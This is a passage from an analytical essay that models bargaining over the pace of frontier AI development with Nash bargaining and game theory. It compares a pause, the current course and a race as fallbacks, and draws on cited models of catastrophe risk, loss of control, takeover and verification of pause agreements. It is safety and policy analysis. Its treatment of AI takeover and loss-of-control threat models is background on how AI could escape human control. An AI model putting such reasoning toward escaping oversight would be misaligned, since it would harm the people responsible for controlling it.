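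These ceilings apply to someone who cares only about the length of her own life. Anyone who also cares a lot about humanity's survival will accept much less risk to escape a pause. Häggström's *Full Speed Ahead* criticises Bostrom's paper for its single-minded focus on people alive today.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom also lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Five of them are mainly about the campaign, which could produce empty regulation, discredit its supporters if no catastrophe follows, intensify international competition, radicalise some activists or unite the industry against safety researchers. These five don't help us estimate what a pause would be worth to the parties once it was in force.

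A pause might come too early, so that people lose patience before a useful pause is possible. Development might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in exempt military programmes. Countries might accuse each other of cheating, and enforcement might require controls that push the world toward totalitarianism. A recession might make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources. The dangers of existing AI would last longer, without better AI to help manage them. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that development leaps ahead when the pause ends. A pause meant to be brief might also become permanent.

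Some of these failures would matter to the cautious party as much as to the eager one, and they weaken her veto. Suppose an agreed slowdown would include inspections but a pause after failed talks would not, and she values that pause at −0.05 on her scale. Her gain from a pace x is then 0.4x − x² + 0.05. The fastest pace she would accept rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the agreed pace rises from 0.26 to about 0.31.

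### Does a pause reduce the risk of catastrophe?

The answer depends mostly on what researchers learn while development has stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single lab during the period between two milestones. At the start its AI can fully automate software engineering, and at the end its AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At each moment, the danger of catastrophe is

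[h + k × speed] × e^(−S).

h is the danger per month of operating the current model, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Both rise as models improve. S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A pause cuts the speed to zero, so the danger of taking new steps disappears while the danger from the current model remains. If the lab keeps doing safety research during the pause, S grows, which reduces the danger from the current model and from the stronger models that come later.

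Gan's numerical scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its computing power from capability research to safety, and then follows its original path, the chance falls to 15%. Waiting at the start adds little risk because early models are not very dangerous, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

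Later on, a month of waiting gives less protection and has greater downsides. An extra month of pause is worthwhile until month 16.7 if the lab moves its research computing to safety, but only until month 14.8 if all the computing goes to customers, since the lab then learns more slowly. After these points, waiting does more harm than good because the current model is so dangerous and so little development remains.

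If safety research teaches the lab nothing, the cutoff is earlier, at about month 13, and a pause that begins later raises the risk. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then spends less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that the danger of a step doesn't depend on how quickly the lab takes it. If rushing makes the steps more dangerous, the leap after a pause could cancel the benefit.

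In Gan's model, a slower pace isn't always safer. In one case, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of the lab's computing, which stretches the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces no knowledge, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model. In the running example, danger shrinks steadily as the pace falls, which is reasonable if extra time produces useful safety knowledge and doubtful if it doesn't.

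As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, and his starting figure of 75% is high. He cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. Two parties could accept his model and still disagree about what a pause is worth if one expects safety research to work and the other doesn't.

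Customers also lose from a pause. Among plans that begin with a period of pure safety research, Gan looks for the one that loses the least value while keeping the danger below about 5% a month and delaying no milestone by more than a year. If safety research is as productive as his scenario assumes, the lab does only safety research for 7.5 months, and customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years and about 4% over five years. An eager party who offers the cautious party more safety is therefore also accepting delayed products.

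### Short, conditional and permanent pauses

A short pause is a weak threat for the cautious party, because most of the period she is bargaining over comes after it ends. If failed talks would bring one year of pause and then nine years at a pace of 0.6, and utility builds up evenly over time, she values that outcome at 0.9 × (−0.12), or about −0.11. The fastest pace she would accept then rises from 0.4 to 0.58.

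Pauses can expire by design or because of competition. In his paper on verifying agreements between countries, Gan discusses Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to halt frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would advance beyond the frozen frontier faster in the last year than in the first. Bostrom describes a shorter pause, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions until a competitor catches up.

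**Conditional pauses.** A pause could also last until developers meet a safety standard. Bostrom finds some support for this in a model where researchers test an AI system repeatedly as they make it safer. In this model, the best policy is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Under such a rule, the cautious party has no veto once the system passes, even if she still has fears, and much of the power moves to the people who set and judge the tests. Bostrom warns that it could be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

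The length of a conditional pause is also hard to predict. When Gan caps monthly danger and lets the lab slow down enough to stay under the cap, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as his scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. An eager party who agrees to stop "until it is safe" may therefore be accepting a delay of anywhere from one year to more than four years.

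*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* argues against waiting to pause until danger is closer. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so a late pause may come after someone has already trained a dangerous system. Bostrom prefers a late pause, arguing that researchers learn most when they can study the actual system, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's scenario partly supports each view. If research productivity stays constant, pausing at once is best. If productivity triples along the way and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is about month 9, though this lowers risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at once.

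**Permanent pauses.** A permanent pause is a worse fallback for the eager party, who loses any chance of developing AI further, and this weakens his bargaining position. If he values it at −0.5 on his scale and the cautious party still values it at zero, the agreed pace falls from 0.26 to 0.23. The worse the pause is for him, the closer the agreed pace gets to her favourite, 0.2. But she would also lose the slow development she likes best. If she values the pause at −0.05, the agreed pace rises again, to about 0.27.

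Parties may not know which kind of pause they face. Bostrom thinks an international ban is especially likely to become permanent, because strict enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. He also describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they will have a personal reason to wait a few more decades, and so will their successors when those decades have passed.

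## What pace results if disagreement means the current course or a race?

If failed talks lead to a pause, the cautious party can stop development by refusing to sign. If development continues when talks fail, she loses that veto, and the eager party can block any proposal to slow down.

If the current course is a pace of 0.8, its value relative to a pause is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.8² = −0.32 to the cautious party and 2 × 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.96 to the eager party. The disagreement point is therefore (−0.32, 0.96) instead of (0, 0). Any pace below 0.8 is worse for the eager party than no agreement, and any pace above 0.8 is worse for the cautious party. Nash bargaining therefore leaves the pace at 0.8.

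Bargaining leaves the pace at 0.8 because that lies between the parties' favourite paces, 0.2 and 1, and so is already Pareto efficient. Giving either party more bargaining weight makes no difference, because weights only affect how the parties divide a gain, and here there is none. A lottery over paces doesn't help either, since both parties would rather have its average pace for certain.

The same thing happens whenever people bargain over a single issue and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the current course lies between the slowest and fastest favourites, any change makes somebody worse off. Larger groups are more likely to be stuck, because one person who wants to go faster and one who wants to go slower are enough to block any change.

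The parties have something to bargain over if the current course lies outside that range. At a current course of 0.1, both would gain by speeding up, and they would agree on about 0.23. The more relevant case is when competition pushes developers beyond the pace they would choose for everyone. Suppose the eager party's gain were 1.2x − x², so that he preferred a pace of 0.6 and kept to 0.8 only because his rivals did. Both parties would then want to slow down, and the Nash solution would be about 0.55. Some AI companies may be in this position, since Axios reported growing support for a joint slowdown.

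### Adding a second issue

If the current course lies between the parties' preferred paces, they can still make a deal by adding something else to the talks. Suppose the cautious party can offer the eager party something, such as land and electricity for data centres, that lowers her utility by 0.05 and raises his by 0.10. With this in the deal, both do better than on the current course at any slower pace between about 0.63 and 0.76, and the Nash solution is about 0.69.

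Safety spending may instead raise the agreed pace. Suppose a joint research programme that costs almost nothing could halve the danger at every pace, changing the parties' gains to 0.4x − 0.5x² for the cautious party and 2x − 0.5x² for the eager one. If the pace stayed at 0.8, her gain would rise from −0.32 to 0 and his from 0.96 to 1.28. But the Nash solution is a pace of about 0.95, because he gains more from speed once it is safer. She is still much better off than before, at about −0.07. A cautious party who offers safety measures should expect the eager party to ask for more speed in return.

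Economists who study climate treaties call this kind of deal issue linkage. Yu, van Ierland and colleagues note in *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (2017) that countries can link emissions talks to trade or technology, and that this favours rich countries because they have more to offer or withhold.

### A race as the fallback

Suppose instead that failed talks lead to a race. Both parties develop at full speed, and each loses a further 0.5 (an invented figure) from the danger that racing adds.

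At full speed the cautious party would have 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the race reduces this to −1.1. The eager party would have 2 − 1 = 1, and the race reduces this to 0.5. The Nash product is therefore

(0.4x − x² + 1.1)(2x − x² − 0.5).

Setting its slope to zero gives

4x³ − 7.2x² + 0.4x + 2 = 0,

and the only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.73. At that pace the cautious party has −0.24, which is 0.86 better than the race. The eager party has 0.93, which is 0.43 better. As a check, raising the pace by 0.001 would cost her about 0.12% of her gain and add about 0.12% to his.

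The cautious party would now accept any pace, even full speed, since full speed without a race is better for her than full speed with one. The eager party would accept any pace above 0.29. Both stand to lose if talks fail, so they have many possible agreements to choose from.

We can also divide the two losses differently while keeping their sum at 1. If the eager party races alone while the cautious party holds back, the cautious party might lose 0.8 and the eager party 0.2, and the agreed pace is then about 0.87. If the cautious party would instead lose 0.2 and the eager party 0.8, perhaps because the eager party would probably lose the race or would face heavy sanctions, the agreed pace is about 0.61.

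| If talks fail | Utilities from disagreement (cautious, eager) | Paces both would accept | Agreed pace | Utilities at the agreed pace (cautious, eager) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | (0, 0) | 0 to 0.40 | **0.26** | (0.04, 0.45) |
| Current course of 0.8 | (−0.32, 0.96) | 0.80 only | **0.80** | (−0.32, 0.96) |
| Mutual race, each loses 0.5 | (−1.1, 0.5) | 0.29 to 1 | **0.73** | (−0.24, 0.93) |
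| Unilateral race, cautious loses 0.8, eager 0.2 | (−1.4, 0.8) | 0.55 to 1 | **0.87** | (−0.41, 0.98) |
| Race, cautious loses 0.2, eager 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.2) | 0.11 to 1 | **0.61** | (−0.13, 0.85) |

A reader can recompute every row from a single equation. If the cautious party gets c from disagreement and the eager party gets e, the agreed pace is a root of

4x³ − 7.2x² + 2(0.8 + c + e)x − (0.4e + 2c) = 0.

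### Why the division of losses matters

The parties' preferences about pace are the same in every row, and only the fallback changes. The pace moves against the party with more to lose from failure. At the Nash solution, speeding up slightly must add the same percentage to his gain as it takes from hers. If failure would be worse for him, his gain from any agreement is larger, so a little extra speed adds a smaller percentage to it, and the agreed pace is slower.

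Each party loses 0.5 in the mutual race, but the units are arbitrary, so each loss can be compared only with the same party's other gains and losses. The cautious party would lose 0.64 if she had to accept the other party's favourite pace instead of her own, and he would lose 0.64 if he had to accept hers. In the mutual race, each party therefore loses about 78% as much as it would by giving in completely on pace. Rescaling either party's utility changes neither these percentages nor the agreed pace.

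The total size of the losses also matters, though less as they grow. If a race added no danger, failure would mean an orderly full speed, and the agreed pace would be 1. With equal losses of 0.1 the agreed pace is 0.85, with equal losses of 1 it is 0.69, and with equal losses of 5 it is 0.62. As equal losses grow further, the pace approaches 0.60, halfway between the two parties' preferred paces. If the cautious party's loss stays at four times the eager party's, the pace approaches 0.84 instead, and with the ratio reversed it approaches 0.36. So when both parties would lose a lot from a race, the pace depends almost entirely on the ratio of their losses.

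The cautious party gets a better agreement when failure to agree means a mutual race than when it means the current course, even though she dreads the race more. The eager party has no reason to compromise if the fallback is the current course, but a race would hurt him too. She loses this advantage if she would bear too much of the damage. When the two parties' losses from a race add up to 1, the agreed pace is slower than 0.8 only if her loss is less than 0.65. Because a worse fallback can improve a party's deal, parties have a motive to make failure worse for each other.

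How much each side loses from a race also depends on its chance of winning. Tomasik describes a race whose winner takes control of the future, and suggests that each side's share of a compromise should roughly reflect its chance of winning. A side with an 80% chance would expect 80 out of 100 from fighting and refuse any deal worth less. He concedes that this clashes with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but thinks bargains are "necessarily weighted by power". A developer with a big lead may see a race as only a small loss, and can then hold out for a pace like 0.87.

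### A parallel in geoengineering

The bargain over pace has much the same structure as the debate over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Everyone would share the resulting temperature, countries would prefer different amounts of cooling, and one country could probably afford to do it alone. Economists call a country in that position a free-driver.

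*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) models two countries with single-peaked preferences over temperature. Each pays for its own interventions, and side payments aren't allowed. The countries can sign a treaty to cool by the amount that maximises the sum of their payoffs, or a moratorium under which neither intervenes. If they sign neither, each does what is best for itself.

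This example uses the paper's formulas and the values from its plots, which make the two countries' preferred temperature changes average 2°C of cooling. Suppose country A wants 4.5°C of cooling and country B wants 0.5°C of warming. If only cooling is possible, A cools the planet by 3°C on its own and B can do nothing about it. The joint treaty would cool it by only 1.8°C, so A refuses. Splitting the cost equally with B makes some compromise worthwhile for A, but not when their preferred temperatures are more than 4°C apart, and here they are 5°C apart. A never favors the moratorium.

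If B can warm the planet, for instance by releasing greenhouse gases, A cools by 5.8°C and B warms by 4.2°C, leaving a net cooling of 1.6°C. They spend so much on offsetting each other's efforts that A prefers the joint treaty to this "climate clash" and would even accept the moratorium. B also prefers the treaty to the clash, but likes the moratorium best.

A breakdown that hurts both sides therefore leads the free-driver to negotiate, just as the mutual race moves the eager party away from 0.8. But the resulting deal may not be a good one. When both treaties are acceptable and the countries disagree over which is better, Heyen and colleagues assume that they adopt the moratorium. With these numbers, the payoffs sum to less under the moratorium than when A set the temperature alone.

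Unlike the agreement in the pace example, the joint treaty and the moratorium don't come from a Nash bargain. The treaty maximises the sum of payoffs, and the moratorium fixes both countries' interventions at zero. The cautious party in the AI case also has no obvious equivalent of warming the planet back up. If she can't make a race worse for the eager party, her position is closer to B's when only cooling is possible.

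### A Nash bargain over emissions

Economists have applied Nash's solution to emissions cuts. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, represents the negotiation as a product of countries' utilities, each measured relative to business as usual. He argues that this model no longer describes the Paris Agreement, where countries set their own contributions. For that agreement, he models each country as giving the others' payoffs less weight than its own.

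Yu and colleagues put numbers into such a bargain by dividing the world into 12 regions and estimating each one's costs and benefits from cutting emissions between 2010 and 2110. Without an agreement, each region makes only the cuts whose local benefits cover their costs. This lowers first-year emissions by about 6.9% relative to making no cuts, compared with 37.7% under full cooperation. Over the century, full cooperation raises the world's net gains from about $17 trillion to $59 trillion in present value.

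That gap gives the regions plenty to bargain over, unlike the parties stuck at 0.8. Each region ignores the benefit its emissions cuts bring to the other 11, so they all cut too little. AI developers would likewise move too fast if each ignored the danger its speed creates for others, as in the case where even the eager party would like everyone to slow down.

However, full cooperation doesn't automatically benefit every region. China would go from a gain of about $284 billion to a loss of $1.35 trillion, because its emissions are cheap to cut and the plan therefore assigns it large cuts. India's gain would fall from $182 billion to $21 billion. Both would do better without the agreement, so the other regions have to compensate them.

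Nash's solution determines these payments. Yu and colleagues tried five sets of bargaining weights, including one based on the size of each economy and another on how patient each region is. The United States, Japan and Europe pay under all five. With weights based on economic size, Japan pays about $8.9 trillion over the century, Europe $8.1 trillion and the United States $1.3 trillion, while China receives $4.4 trillion.

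Because the regions can pay each other in dollars, Nash's rule determines only who pays whom, not how much a given group cuts. The pace example has no payments, so the rule has to set the pace itself, and changing the fallback changes that pace.

A region that leaves a climate deal still benefits from the others' emissions cuts. Yu and colleagues therefore checked which groups would be stable, meaning that no member would rather leave and no outsider would rather join. With equal weights, the best stable group is China, India and Brazil, which achieves about 9% of the possible improvement in world welfare. With weights based on economic size, the best stable group is the United States, China, Brazil and the richer Asian economies, which achieves 23%.

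The result improves to 36%, with a group made up of Europe, China, India and some smaller economies, if the bargain guarantees each member at least its outside option, meaning what it could get by leaving. The disagreement point is still the outcome with no agreement at all. A pace agreement could also give its members a reason to leave. A country that left might benefit from the lower risk created by others' restraint while it sped ahead, so countries could still abandon an agreement that is better for everyone than a race.

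### What breakdown costs can and can't explain

Okada (2004), in *International Negotiations on Climate Change*, applied a weighted Nash bargain to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrialised countries. He took the total cut as fixed and asked how the parties would share its cost. In his model, each party's bill under the treaty is

its breakdown cost − its weight × (everyone's breakdown costs − the total cost of the treaty),

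where a party's breakdown cost is what it would lose if the talks failed, and the weights add up to 1. The term in brackets is the saving from reaching an agreement.

Suppose there are four parties of equal weight, and one party's breakdown cost rises by $100 million. The saving to be shared also rises by $100 million. That party gets a quarter of the increase, so its bill rises by $75 million, and each of the other three pays $25 million less. This is the same effect as in the pace example, with money in place of speed.

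Okada had no reliable estimates of the breakdown costs, so he worked backwards from the actual treaty, looking for costs that would make its limits the Nash solution for the European Union, the former Soviet Union, Japan and the United States. With weights based on economic size, the limits fit only if the former Soviet Union gained from the failure of the talks, which he considered unlikely. With equal weights, or weights based on population, they fit if the European Union and the United States expected to lose more from failure than Japan and the former Soviet Union did.

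This is weak evidence for the theory, since Okada chose the breakdown costs to fit the outcome and many other sets of costs would have fitted equally well. There is also some evidence against the costs he chose. He calculated that trading emissions permits would save the United States only about $52 million, compared with about $470 million for Europe. In 2001 the United States turned against the treaty, and Okada found no sign that it had expected failure to be very damaging.

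## What would happen if no agreement on pace were reached?

Okada could infer from a signed treaty what its parties might have expected if they had failed to agree. But nobody has signed a treaty on the pace of AI development, so most of what we know about the disagreement point comes from models of rivals who have no agreement. Some of these models end in a race and others in restraint. The result depends mostly on how much the models assume the winner gains and how well each rival can see what the other is doing.

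### When would companies hold back on their own?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and set a threshold below which AI is harmless. Once the more advanced firm crosses the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, tends to rise as capability gets further ahead of safety.

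A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. Suppose the firms start level at the threshold. They can pace, which here means moving at speed g so that no danger arises, and their profits then grow at g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they live with a hazard λ, which we can treat as constant. Racing is better for both when the extra growth exceeds the hazard:

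λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Above that point both firms would rather pace, but they may race anyway. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows to speed g for a short while, it avoids the hazard but loses (1 − g)α in growth, which permanently reduces its lead. It therefore keeps racing unless λ is greater than (1 − g)α. This cutoff is higher than the first because a firm that slows down alone doesn't hold back its rival.

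In one of the paper's illustrations α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The firms race if the hazard is below 0.5. Above 1, a permanent race can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. In between, either racing or pacing can last. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms do better if they both pace. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 on the model's scale if it slows down against a rival that always races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the race going.

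In this middle range, the prospect that a breach would set off a race can hold firms to a moderate pace, but only if they can detect the breach. Companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released. If a rival sees new capabilities only after a lag L, a cheating firm can build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone reacts, so pacing holds only if L is short enough. Under the paper's formula, with the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, the longest workable lag is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

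Firms that are already far past the threshold may race even if they would have paced themselves from a better starting point. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and their existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime. If frontier AI is already well ahead of safety research, we should therefore expect less voluntary restraint than the cutoffs suggest.

The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, so executives who also care about surviving one would slow down more readily than the model predicts. The model also includes only two firms. The danger depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead, so two cautious companies couldn't contain it if a third overtook them.

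### How long can a country pause alone?

Gan models a leading country that is six months ahead of a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this second source dries up as the gap narrows, because there is less left to absorb. Let u be the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, it catches up after

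lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

The AI Futures Project proposed that a leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before being overtaken. The formula gives this result only if u is about 3.9, which means that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. If it were zero, the follower would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it had the leader's computing power, because its research would also speed up.

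*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a shorter estimate, suggesting that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a global halt, and a short lead strengthens its case that everyone must stop together.

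In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. A 12-month joint pause is barely safer than a lone one, so the main advantage of pausing jointly is that the pause can last longer. The chance falls to 7% with a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3% with one of 36 months, whereas a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months.

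These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by stopping it. If both countries instead complete the takeoff period, a 24-month joint pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79%. Whether a pause protects anyone in this scenario depends heavily on what the winner does afterwards.

A leader can also make things worse by slowing down without stopping. One rule that Gan examines caps the danger from the leader's AI each month. It lowers the chance that the leader's own programme causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, and the unrestrained follower catches up then.

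Without monitoring, the two countries in Gan's model always race, because each gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever the other does. But Gan assumes this order of payoffs, so we can't learn from the model whether real governments face it. Two other models lead to opposite conclusions about whether they do.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be before states stopped?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If the winner takes everything, losing to a safe winner is worth 0, so C is the gap between defeat and catastrophe divided by the gap between victory and defeat. Both gaps are between a state's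 own outcomes, so C doesn't depend on comparing payoffs across states.

A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and a state whose rival is racing will pause anyway if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here W is the advantage of winning (1 if the winner takes everything), q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves a state's odds. B equals 0.15 divided by technological uncertainty. The table gives the thresholds when W is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1, as in the paper's main example.

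| State's own chance of winning | Smallest C at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Smallest C at which it pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | any | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two evenly matched states race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state is far ahead, at 90% against 10%, and C is 2, the leader pauses alone and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. If C is 5 instead, both pause without a treaty.

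Evenly matched states also pause more readily when winning matters less. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because neither state can then be confident that it would win a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker result, that no catastrophe is bad enough to stop the race. The paper models two states that are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that success is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each state 500, and there is a 70% chance that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first can expect

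0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 − 10 = −90,

while the other gets −0.3 × 500 = −150. Each state would rather be first, even though it expects to lose from deploying. The catastrophe costs both states 150 on average, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Raising its cost to 5,000 wouldn't change the choice.

The cancellation depends on someone deploying soon. If neither state did, both would get 0, which is better than −90 or −150. The paper acknowledges that its game begins when the race is already under way, whereas players in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon decide beforehand whether to cooperate. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain. The paper also acknowledges that a leader would have no reason to hurry if it could verify that its rival was far from deploying.

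The two models also differ over what waiting achieves. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses and then wins does so safely, so its caution lowers the danger for both. In the preemption model, the danger at a given moment is the same whoever deploys, so one state's caution protects nobody unless it also delays the other. The result is worse still if a state believes its safety methods are better than its rival's, because a greater fear of catastrophe then gives it a stronger reason to deploy first.

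Second place matters as well. In the preemption model, a state has a reason to go first only if

(1 − 2S) × (chance of safe AI) × (value of AI) > cost of deploying,

where S is the share of the benefits that goes to the state in second place. When the two share the benefits equally, the left side is zero and neither gains by rushing.

### When would the leader still join a treaty?

A state that is well ahead may prefer its chances in a race to any treaty. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on computer chips that can verify how people use them, work out when it would join anyway. They set the value of a treaty to 1 and the value of defeat or catastrophe to 0. The leader joins if

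(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the leader joins as long as its chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie add that a leader with an 80% chance might still join given plausible values, but with their own example values it wouldn't. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39. They also suggest that the laggard could offer concessions, and raising the treaty's value to the leader by a little over 8% would be enough.

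Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes racing look worse than it probably is. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. For example, if defeat were worth 0.3, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would get 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 1.13, from racing, so it would want a concession of about 13%.

One proposed treaty would preserve the current balance of power, whereas the pause in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* only makes the contest safer, since one state still wins. A government will value a pause less if it thinks the pause will only delay its defeat than if it thinks the pause will preserve its position.

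### Doubts about the race and its dangers

All of these models give the winner a large advantage, but some researchers doubt that it would be so large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who challenge the assumption that winning would be decisive. Gan's calculations also give some reason for doubt. If the follower advances in secret while the leader observes a 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader's paused AI. But the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because at the same level of capability the follower's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed. Cheating then benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side finishes.

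Gan's starting figure of 75% is also much higher than the other estimates he cites. If full-speed development by one country instead carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race in his scenario would carry a 28% chance, and countries would gain much less from pausing. At his baseline cost of monitoring, they would support an agreement for only the first few days of a pause, compared with almost 19 months in his main example.

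People who think the hazard is low may see nothing wrong with fast development. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, so they have no shared loss to avoid. People with these beliefs would expect failed talks to lead to development at full speed, without much added danger.

Another worry is that slowing down would serve the companies that propose it. The same paper cites critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A smaller competitor might see a pace agreement between leading labs as a cartel, even if the labs see it as a safety measure.

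### What events suggest

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, and about 60% of respondents in one poll supported the pause. Companies went on to train more powerful systems, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company later that year.

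In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Its polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Around the same time, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in working toward superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited his plan as evidence that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

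The 2026 calls for a slower pace came from inside the industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July describes its signatories as employees of frontier AI companies, and rival executives backed Amodei's call two months later. We would expect this from companies in the middle range of the two-firm model, where each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. But a company that planned to race would have little reason to say so, and it could endorse a slower pace without having to slow down until someone enforced it. The letter's request for new tools suggests that its signatories don't think the existing ones are good enough.

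*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would bring a moratorium closer. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results, the declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of national AI safety institutes that followed. None of these measures limited the pace of development, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The measures are better evidence that governments were worried than that they would stop development.

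### Which disagreement point is realistic?

The table sets out what each source implies would happen without an agreement, and the assumption that matters most to its answer.

| Source | Parties | Outcome without an agreement | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two companies | A race or a moderate pace, depending on the hazard | Companies can soon see each other's progress |
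| Gan | Two countries | A race | Advancing always pays more than pausing |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Two states | A race, a joint pause, or a pause by the leader alone | How much worse catastrophe is than defeat |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Two states | A race | Someone will deploy soon in any case |
| Aarne and Petrie | Two powers or blocs | A race | Defeat is as bad as catastrophe |
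| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | States | Development continues wherever nobody has stopped it | Leads are short |

A pause is the least realistic fallback at present. It would need either a law that stopped development until the parties agreed or a fear of catastrophe strong enough that rivals stopped voluntarily. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the proposed international agreement, accept that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist. A government could still create this fallback for its own companies by passing such a law before they negotiated.

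If companies reached no agreement, the most realistic outcome is that they would continue on their current course, which competition could push toward a race. Their leaders' statements make some mutual restraint believable, but it would be fragile because there are many companies and they can hide their progress. If they did restrain themselves without a contract, they would already be moving at a moderate speed and would have less to bargain over.

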